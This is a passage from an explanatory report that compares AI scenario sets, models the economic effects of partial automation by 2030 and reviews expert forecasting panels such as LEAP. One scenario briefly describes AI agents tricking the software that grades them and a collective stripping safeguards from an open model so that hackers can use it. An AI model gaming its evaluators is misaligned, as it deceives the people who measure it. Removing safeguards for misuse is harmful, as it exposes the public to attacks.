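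The office also states that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. It expects the real future to contain elements of each, and perhaps to move from one to another. A slowdown like the one in Slow Burn could end in the 2030s with a breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared. The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

### Two sets that turn on automated research

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, each with two endings. It describes the scenarios as depending mainly on whether AI-automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and on whether one developer dominates or several compete.

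In Plateau, the supply of good training data runs short, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. In 2027 the fictional leading company makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but useful and affordable AI tools keep spreading. In another, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective then breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions for a wave of attacks.

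The second ending is hardly a plateau. Two worlds that look the same in early 2027 diverge because of one training run, and nobody watching them until then could have predicted the split.

The other four scenarios have more capable AI. In Big AI, agents transform office work under human supervision, and a few companies gain enormous power. In Diplomacy, AI makes solid gains until a serious incident slows development. That scenario ends in either carefully licensed progress or a pause that competition undermines. Arms Race ends in war or a long standoff. In Takeoff, automated research leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

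Training runs grow at similar rates in all of these at first, by 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times in Takeoff, but the results differ much more. The Centre for Future Generations uses a benchmark of AI research tasks on which the best AI scored 0.75 in 2024, and it expects scores to top out at around 1.7. Scores rise by up to about 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.25 in the faster ones. At those rates, AI would take more than nine years to reach the top score in a gradual scenario and less than four in a fast one.

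In *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, Convergence Analysis considers the narrower question of which routes could lead to transformative AI by 2035. It starts from what it calls strategic parameters, features of the world that determine which policies would work. The main ones here are whether scaling (training AI with ever more computing power) hits a serious obstacle and whether AI begins to improve AI.

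| Route | Does scaling hit a serious obstacle? | What leads to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | More computing power is enough |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Revenue from AI pays for more computing power, which leads to better AI and more revenue |
| New Spark | Yes | AI researchers keep progress going at its old pace, starting close to the goal |
| New Engine | Yes | AI researchers make progress much faster |
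| Dual Engine | No | Scaling continues and AI researchers speed it up further |
| Two further routes | Not decisive | Developers find a new approach to building AI |

All seven routes reach the goal because the question was how AI could get there. But the table also shows how AI could fall short. If scaling hits an obstacle, AI revenue can't pay for a way around it, and AI can't take over research, the result looks like Plateau. If AI researchers only maintain the old pace and the goal is still far away, progress continues but transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2035.

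Convergence Analysis argues that having so many plausible routes to transformative AI should make people more confident in an early date. A reader of the report asked whether seven plausible routes make an early date likely. They might not, because some routes share requirements. New Spark, New Engine and Dual Engine all need AI that can do AI research, so all three fail if that proves too hard. The number of routes is better evidence against the view that a single obstacle, such as a shortage of data, would rule out an early date.

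### Is scaling enough?

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement among experts to three questions. The first, on capability, is whether AGI needs fundamentally new ideas or only more computing power and data.

All three sets include the same obstacles: too little good data, too little computing power, too little money, and AI that can't complete long tasks reliably. The sets differ in which obstacle comes first. In Plateau, companies have plenty of chips, but using more of them stops producing much better AI, so investors leave. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the chip supply. Slow Burn combines a shortage of computing power with weak data and the limits of current designs.

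So "slow progress" describes at least two kinds of world. Cheaper chips would restart progress in Open Frontier but do little in Plateau, where developers need better ideas. A planner who tracks only whether AI is slowing down cannot tell the two apart.

Sarma and colleagues think the best test will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect these models to score better on benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the models will also handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, especially long ones and those that depend on working out what causes what.

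### How quickly does capable AI spread?

Sarma and colleagues' second question is how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. Convergence Analysis leaves this question out because it counts transformative AI as having arrived once it exists in a laboratory. The UK Government Office for Science covers the question in the most detail. It compares AI adoption in Slow Burn to the spread of electricity, in Open Frontier to that of the internet, and in Augmented Growth to that of smartphones. In its other two scenarios, AI spreads faster than any earlier technology.

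Current evidence supports both sides. ChatGPT gained users at record speed, but only about a quarter of UK firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms did. Sarma and colleagues also cite a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

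Slow adoption can last a long time without any technical cause. The office thinks that if the barriers in Slow Burn persist, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. Augmented Growth could also last years, but it depends on laws and habits that keep people involved in the work. The office warns that these may weaken as society gets used to AI.

### Does AI stay near human level?

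The third question is how fast takeoff will be, meaning how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level at the most important mental tasks. In one view, progress speeds up but remains visible, because AI that helps research a little comes before AI that helps a lot. In another, automated research compresses years of progress into months, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. In a third, shortages of hardware, data or ideas persist, so a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence.

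The sets disagree most about what happens when AI does much of the work of AI research. On the UK's middle trajectory, AI does a large share of that research, but the returns diminish because computing power and good data are scarce. AI could then remain near human level for years. In Take-Off, the same automation leads to rapid self-improvement, and AI passes human level too quickly for institutions to be built around it. New Spark and New Engine differ in almost the same way.

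The early stages have gone by quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to METR measurements cited by the office, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The office also quotes a longer-run doubling time of seven months, but at that rate the length would have reached only about 40 minutes. Early in 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

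A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. If the doubling time stayed between four and seven months, AI would reach tasks of that length between mid-2027 and spring 2028, well before the 2030 date of the UK's middle trajectory. But this projection is for tidy software tasks that AI completes half the time, and the middle trajectory requires AI that can do most remote jobs with few errors. The office warns against extrapolating from this one measure.

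### Choosing to limit AI

In all these slow scenarios, something outside the developers' control holds AI back. But *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote for the Foresight Institute, includes one in which people limit AI on purpose. In this scenario, "Tool AI", developers build powerful systems that help people but have little ability to act by themselves. These systems are meant to provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI without the danger of losing control of it. The other scenario is about decentralised development with an emphasis on defensive technology.

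AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that a narrow tool can transform a field. But the Government Office for Science points out that AlphaFold's approach doesn't transfer easily to sciences with much less data. If most fields have that little data, a world that relied on narrow tools would miss out on more of AI's benefits than its supporters hope.

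Commercial pressure is a bigger problem for tool AI. The UK's AI Security Institute studied over 1,000 public software interfaces that let AI use outside tools. It found that by mid-2025, new ones for finance were increasingly letting AI take consequential actions, such as transferring assets, instead of just reading data. Tool AI could last only if governments or developers kept enforcing its limits while their competitors profited from ignoring them. It still belongs in a scenario set because it is the clearest case of partial progress that people could choose.

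### Futures that the sets leave out

Planners choose a set's axes and decide which combinations to drop, so they can easily leave out the future that happens. In the UK set, for example, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, and the office assumes in its high-adoption futures that AI costs much less than a human worker. So none of its scenarios matches a world in which AI can do most human work but costs too much, which some forecasters may consider the most likely form of partial progress. The office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but it didn't write a scenario for that case.

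Merging scenarios can have the same effect. The 2023 set included a scenario in which highly capable AI scored 4 out of 5 for safety. For 2026, the office combined it with a scenario about unpredictable AI and lowered the score to 1. The 2026 set therefore has no scenario in which AI far surpasses people and remains under control.

The Centre for Future Generations dropped the outcome in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. That may be sensible when preparing for emergencies, but a government deciding whether to restrict open models also needs to know what it would lose by restricting them if they turned out to be harmless.

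People who use a set can narrow it further. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it mainly wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. This removed both futures in which AI progress slows, so the exercise can't show which plans would be wasted if progress did slow.

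Events have already exposed gaps in these scenario sets. While Özcan and colleagues were working on theirs, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with American ones, so they added an ending to Takeoff with more developers in more countries. The 2023 UK set had no scenario like Augmented Growth, in which AI is very capable but most people keep their jobs. Outside reviewers and regular updates can fill such gaps, but usually only after someone has noticed them.

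### The slow scenarios in late 2026

Events have already contradicted Plateau's timeline. In the scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026 and a shortage of investment prevents larger training runs. Instead, Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year to late 2026, and AI improved quickly. The scenario also has the largest public models using well over 10²⁷ operations in training, but Kaplan's figures show that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, needed less than a tenth of that. AI progress could still level off later, but at a much higher level.

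The earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from the UK Government Office for Science included a slow scenario called "AI Disappoints", in which AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. By 2026, the office had abandoned that premise and replaced the scenario with "Slow Burn".

Slow Burn is only six months old and describes 2030, but AI may already have reached or passed parts of it. On the slow trajectory, AI can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Even if METR's measure has doubled only every seven months since February, it would have reached about 32 hours, or four working days, by December. The office lists mathematics among the subjects in which AI far outperforms experts on the middle trajectory, but not on the slow one. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath suggests that AI is getting close to that level, although a benchmark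 score doesn't show that it can do original research. Slow Burn also limits AI-guided robots to repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. Waymo's taxis arguably go beyond that, although the office may not have meant to count cars as robots.

Other parts of Slow Burn still fit. In the scenario, skilled people remain better than AI at open-ended work, and the Government Office for Science notes that gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as designing experiments. Low adoption is also still possible, because a more capable model doesn't by itself make a hospital or a law firm quicker to reorganise its work. A planner can keep using the scenario for those organisations, but shouldn't assume that AI will take until 2030 to reach the abilities described in it.

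## What would an economy with partly automated work look like?

The UK's scenarios describe jobs and growth mostly in words. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the US economy to quantify similar futures. The paper, which Anthropic's research institute published in September, covers modest, substantial and extreme change by the start of 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does less than a third of the country's work.

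Korinek's earlier scenarios differed mainly by date. According to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared a future of gradual automation with two in which transformative AI arrived after 5 or 20 years. The new scenarios all end at the same time and differ in how much work AI does by then, so they are more useful for studying partial progress.

### Why automating half the work need not double output

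Here is an invented example. An economy has two equally important kinds of work, office work and physical work. Write x and z for the amount of each that gets done, with both starting at 1, and let total output be

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/z).

If AI takes over the office work and does ten times as much of it, output rises from 1 to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.82. Even an unlimited amount of office work would only bring output up to 2, because extra building plans are of limited use without more builders.

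That assumes the displaced office workers do nothing. If they all moved to physical work and doubled the amount done, output would be 2 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 3.3. So the gain from automation depends heavily on whether the people it displaces can find other useful work.

The formula uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues chose. At this value, if one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, people reduce their relative use of it by only about 5%. Published estimates range from below one to above one. With a value above one, plentiful office work could largely make up for scarce physical work, and the bottleneck would disappear.

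### How the model works

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group, which makes up 62% of employment, consists of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. The other group is everyone else, including builders, drivers and cleaners. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

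These are the main inputs that separate the scenarios:

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it (a is its logarithm) | 35% (a = 0.30) | 57% (a = 0.45) | 123% (a = 0.80) |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
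| New human tasks per 100 automated tasks | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for a job in the other group, relative to one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying m by d gives the share of work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30% depending on the scenario. The share in mid-2026 is about 1.4%, so it would triple by 2030 in the modest scenario and rise more than twentyfold in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues take the starting value of m from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, and they consider that value conservative.

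The gain in productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, is roughly

0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

GDP rises by 8% in that scenario because automation also attracts investment. When AI takes over a task, firms need more computers and data centres to do the work that people did. The capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so this adds roughly five percentage points to GDP.

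Labour's share of income depends mostly on how many tasks workers lose. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all work and replaces workers in three quarters of those cases, so workers lose 9% of all work. New tasks offset a quarter of that loss, leaving a net loss of 6.75%. This reduces labour's share of income by 6.75%, from 60% to about 56%. Two smaller effects nearly cancel each other out.

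The productivity gain, a, doesn't appear in that calculation. An AI that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still eliminates the worker's whole wage for the task, so automation can greatly reduce labour's share while adding little to output.

Displaced workers then look for other jobs. Demand for builders and cleaners grows as the economy does, but an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Pay for cognitive work also adjusts slowly. Each year it closes half the gap to the level at which all cognitive workers would have jobs, and firms lay people off until it reaches that level.

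### Three versions of 2030

The table compares each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
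| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Few people would notice the changes in the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7% reached in 1999, the peak year of the dot-com boom, but overall unemployment rises only from 3.8% to 4.6%.

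In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Builders and cleaners become the bottleneck, so their pay rises by a third. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from 60% to 45% but the economy is 32% larger. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would fully compensate cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

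If growth of 15% a year continued, average incomes would double every five years. That would probably satisfy Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI, even though people would still be doing 70% of the work. It would fall far short of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target.

The model may underestimate growth because it mostly leaves out AI's effect on research. A bigger economy spends more on research, but by 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario. In the model, better ideas don't improve AI, so it can't show the kind of self-improvement that Christiano and Sanders argued about. Full automation might also have very different effects. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, because human labor would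 no longer be a bottleneck.

### Which results depend on uncertain assumptions

The effect on average pay depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. Under this assumption, average pay in the extreme scenario ends up 10% higher than it would be without AI. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for every 1% rise, pay ends up 9% lower, and if investors supply unlimited capital at the old rate of return, it ends up 30% higher. They admit that their 3% figure is higher than past saving rates would suggest for a five-year period, but defend it by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing power and that companies can build it within a year or two.

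The speed at which pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers lose income or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if their pay could fall immediately, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, it would be 3% higher than without AI, with 24% unemployed. GDP varies much less, from 37% above its level without AI when pay falls immediately to 29% above when pay adjusts very slowly. The model's estimates of output are therefore more reliable than its estimates of what happens to any particular worker.

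The model also leaves out two effects that could make the losses worse. Unemployed people spend less, which can cause other workers to lose their jobs. And displaced workers often take a pay cut when they change occupation, but in the model they immediately earn the going rate in the new job.

### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40% of the work it could do. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and cognitive employment 4.2% lower.

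The survey didn't ask about GDP or employment, so the public didn't predict those results. The researchers also used the substantial scenario's values for everything they hadn't asked about. The answers depended heavily on the wording. Responses about the eight tasks imply that the median respondent expected AI to be capable of about 71% of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers estimated how much of their own working time went to tasks that AI would be able to do by 2030, their median answer was 27%. That would be about 17% of all work, which is less than even the modest scenario assumes.

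### Why economists expect less growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked several groups to forecast annual GDP growth directly. Respondents gave an overall forecast, as well as forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

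| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

For slow and moderate progress, the economists' medians for 2025–2029 were 2.0% and 2.6%.

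These are five-year averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the extreme scenario's 15%, which is for a single year. Over the same five years, growth in the model averages about 2.3% in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 8% in the extreme one. So even if progress is rapid, the median economist expects less growth than the model gives for the substantial scenario. This may be partly because AI wouldn't reach the rapid scenario's abilities until the end of 2030. But the economists expected growth of only 3.5% even in the late 2040s, when businesses would have had well over a decade to adopt AI with those abilities.

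The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption, with electricity and personal computers as precedents. Yet their median forecast for rapid progress was that generative AI would assist with 24% of working hours by 2030, which is closer to the extreme scenario's 30% than to the substantial scenario's 12%. The two measures differ, since work that AI does alone takes up no working hours. But the comparison suggests that many economists also expect each use of AI to bring smaller gains, or other problems to offset them. Some mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

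It is hard to say who is right. Korinek and colleagues took their productivity gains from field trials and leading firms, which may not be typical. The economists may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds for the survey, which closed in February 2026, but their final sample had only 69 economists.

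### How much uncertainty comes from not knowing the scenario?

Karger and colleagues divided the uncertainty in the forecasts into two parts. If G is growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(G) = E[Var(G | S)] + Var(E[G | S]).

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the possible values are, and E is the average. The first term is the average uncertainty that would remain after learning which scenario had happened. The second is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the scenario.

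Only 5.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 was between scenarios, and the rest was within them. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, was 1.49 percentage points. Knowing the scenario would reduce it to about 1.46 on average, but knowing that progress had been rapid would increase it to 1.98, because the economists were least sure what such advanced AI would do.

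About 79% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 16% came from disagreement among them about that growth. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues therefore reject the economist Tom Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so any difference between those two counts as uncertainty within a scenario. A rough calculation from the economists' median forecasts and average probabilities suggests that separating the two would raise the share of uncertainty that lies between scenarios from 5% to about 8 or 9%. Two economists could also have imagined quite different AI under the same scenario label, for example with or without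 good robots.

The 5% figure also depends on the economists' belief that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. If they had expected it to bring average growth of 8%, as in the extreme scenario, then all else equal, uncertainty about which scenario would occur would have accounted for about 65% of the variance.

The survey's scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it. Korinek and colleagues specify both, along with the gain from each use and the share of workers replaced, so their scenarios lead to much more distinct economies. A finance ministry that wants scenarios to narrow down future growth or tax revenue should specify all four, because it could infer little from AI's abilities alone.

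### The US economy so far

The US economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, according to the baseline figures that Karger and colleagues used. That is slightly above the 2% a year that Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI. But Karger and colleagues think any effect of AI on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

Labour productivity was growing by about 1.9% a year in the same 2025 baseline. The economists expected growth of 2.0% a year to 2030 overall, and 3.2% if AI progress was rapid.

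Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But a Danish study found similar declines that were largely unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI.

Labour's share of income was about 55.5% in Karger and colleagues' 2025 baseline. Overall, the economists expected it to fall to 54.3% by 2030, or to 52% if AI progress was rapid. The 55.5% doesn't mean the economy has already reached the substantial scenario's 56%, because the model's starting value of 60% is a convention, not a current measurement. A further fall would not by itself be good evidence of AI's effects, since labour's share also fell over the four decades after 1980.

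None of these figures can yet show which scenario is closest to reality, because the three scenarios barely differ before 2027. After that, labour's share should fall by about a percentage point a year in the substantial scenario and by less than a fifth of a point a year in the modest one.

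## What happens when experts put probabilities on scenarios?

Most early surveys of AI researchers asked when machines would match people at everything. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about five levels of capability instead. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. For 90% and 99%, they gave separate dates for a collection of narrow systems and for one broad system that could do all of those tasks. The table gives the median answers in years from 2018.

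| Level | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the lower levels had earlier dates and less uncertainty. The uncertainty is smaller when measured in years, with the 10% and 90% dates 23.5 years apart for the lowest level and 70 years apart for the highest. Relative to how far away the dates are, however, the lowest level is more uncertain. Its 90% date is nearly six times as distant as its 10% date, compared with about three times for the highest level.

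AI that can do 90% of tasks can also do 50%, so subtracting the probability of the first from the probability of the second gives the probability of partial progress. For 2028, ten years after the survey, the median answers imply a 50% chance that narrow systems can do at least half of all tasks and a 10% chance that they can do at least 90%. The difference is a 40% chance that they can do at least half but less than 90%. This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people, and it covers only what AI could do.

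### Three versions of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, started a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. About once a month, the panelists answer five or six questions and explain their answers in writing. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, and it repeats some questions to see whether people have changed their minds.

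The first wave described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs, with human assistants, make quick but incremental advances | Cuts years of research to months or less and creates cancer cures tailored to the patient |
| Freelance software | Handles about half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human engineer does better |
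| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Can replace nearly the whole team | No human worker does better |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Need only normal editing | Could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Business | Does well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Runs projects lasting several days | Runs companies as well as a very good chief executive |
| Cars | Can't yet drive everywhere a person can | Can drive anywhere a person can | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers, and can go off-road |
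| Home robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

On average, the experts gave the slow scenario a 28% probability, the moderate scenario about 49% and the rapid scenario 23%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, and the public gave it 26%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half giving the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%. Their professions explain little of the disagreement. On questions that clearly concern AI progress, only 7.8% of the comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

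The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how much people use it, but an ability counts only if the AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable. A world in which AI could do most human work, but at ten times the human cost, would probably count as slow or moderate progress, as would one in which AI had stalled. LEAP's percentages don't separate these two kinds of partial progress.

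### "Rapid" as the closest match

Days after the institute published its results, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the scenario question in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard first objected to the answer choices. The question asked which scenario would best match reality and had no "none of these" option, so the 23% isn't the chance that everything in the rapid column happens.

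Suppose a forecaster assigns a 5% chance to the whole rapid scenario, including its plumbing robots, and an 18% chance to a world that falls short in some respects but is still closer to rapid than to moderate. The probability that rapid is the best match is then 23%, almost five times the probability that it comes true in full. At least one panellist reasoned similarly, expecting rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics.

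The slow scenario has the same problem at the other end, because it is also the closest match for a world in which AI hardly improves. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead respondents to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists believed the slow scenario had already happened.

Both views are understandable, since the scenario combines easy achievements with hard ones. In February 2026, AI could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time by METR's measure, which roughly meets the slow scenario's requirement for software. But Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single scale, based on whether AI can do a given share of tasks.

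The report's author agreed that the results should have mentioned "best matching" and promised to add it. The author defended using only three scenarios, arguing that a longer list would tire respondents and make their answers worse.

### A forecast of votes

Bouchard's other, more serious criticism was that Murphy and colleagues had reported the survey answers as probabilities. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

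Let p be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of panellists who would vote "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would vote "rapid" if it isn't. The expected vote for rapid is

V = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The blogger titotal worked through a case like this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The example has a panel of 57 people and a respondent who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The respondent expects 49 votes for rapid if progress really is rapid, and 11 if it isn't, because some panellists will disagree. The expected number of votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20. That is 35% of the panel, so the respondent should answer 35% despite believing the chance is 23%.

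The calculation can also be reversed to infer a respondent's belief from their answer. Under the same assumptions about how panellists vote, a respondent who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 6% chance. If the respondent instead expects panellists to vote for rapid only if progress is rapid, the same answer implies a belief of 27%, so the published average is consistent with either belief.

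The best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, which rewards forecasting the average number of votes. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median, which is 11 votes or 19% of the panel.

Few people are likely to do this arithmetic during a survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Respondents who made that mistake may have given their own probability of rapid progress, so the report's original interpretation may be right for an unknown share of the 23%.

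The institute asked about votes because they can be counted, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, leaving no agreed answer against which to score a direct question. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that a stubborn panellist who will always call progress rapid can still give a useful forecast of what other panellists will say. titotal replied that a forecast of votes doesn't distinguish between two beliefs. Someone who expects half the panel to choose rapid might think rapid progress has an even chance, or might think the panel will vote more or less at random.

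By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid. But the mistake affected the question that came closest to asking whether AI would transform the world by 2030. titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probabilities and adding one question about votes that the institute could score. This would have avoided most of the confusion.

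### What the panel thought in 2026

LEAP also has a question that comes closer to this report's definition of transformative AI. Respondents forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, with the Industrial Revolution as one of the examples, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The levels don't overlap, and respondents give a probability for each. The institute can't score the answers, because the question is too subjective to settle.

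In 2025 the experts gave AI an average 32% chance of reaching level 9 or 10. By the spring of 2026 this had risen to 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts put another 35% on level 8, a very large change but still short of an industrial revolution.

Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. So the panel expected more from AI than before, but much of the shift was towards a powerful technology that falls short of being transformative.

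The institute asked about AGI for the first time in the same wave, so the answers can't show whether experts had changed their views on when it will arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question again relied on the panel's judgement, but here experts gave the probability that more than half of panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100.

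If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the probability is about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median for AGI therefore overstates their confidence that it will arrive by then.

### Forecasts inside a scenario

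In later waves, experts forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
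| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
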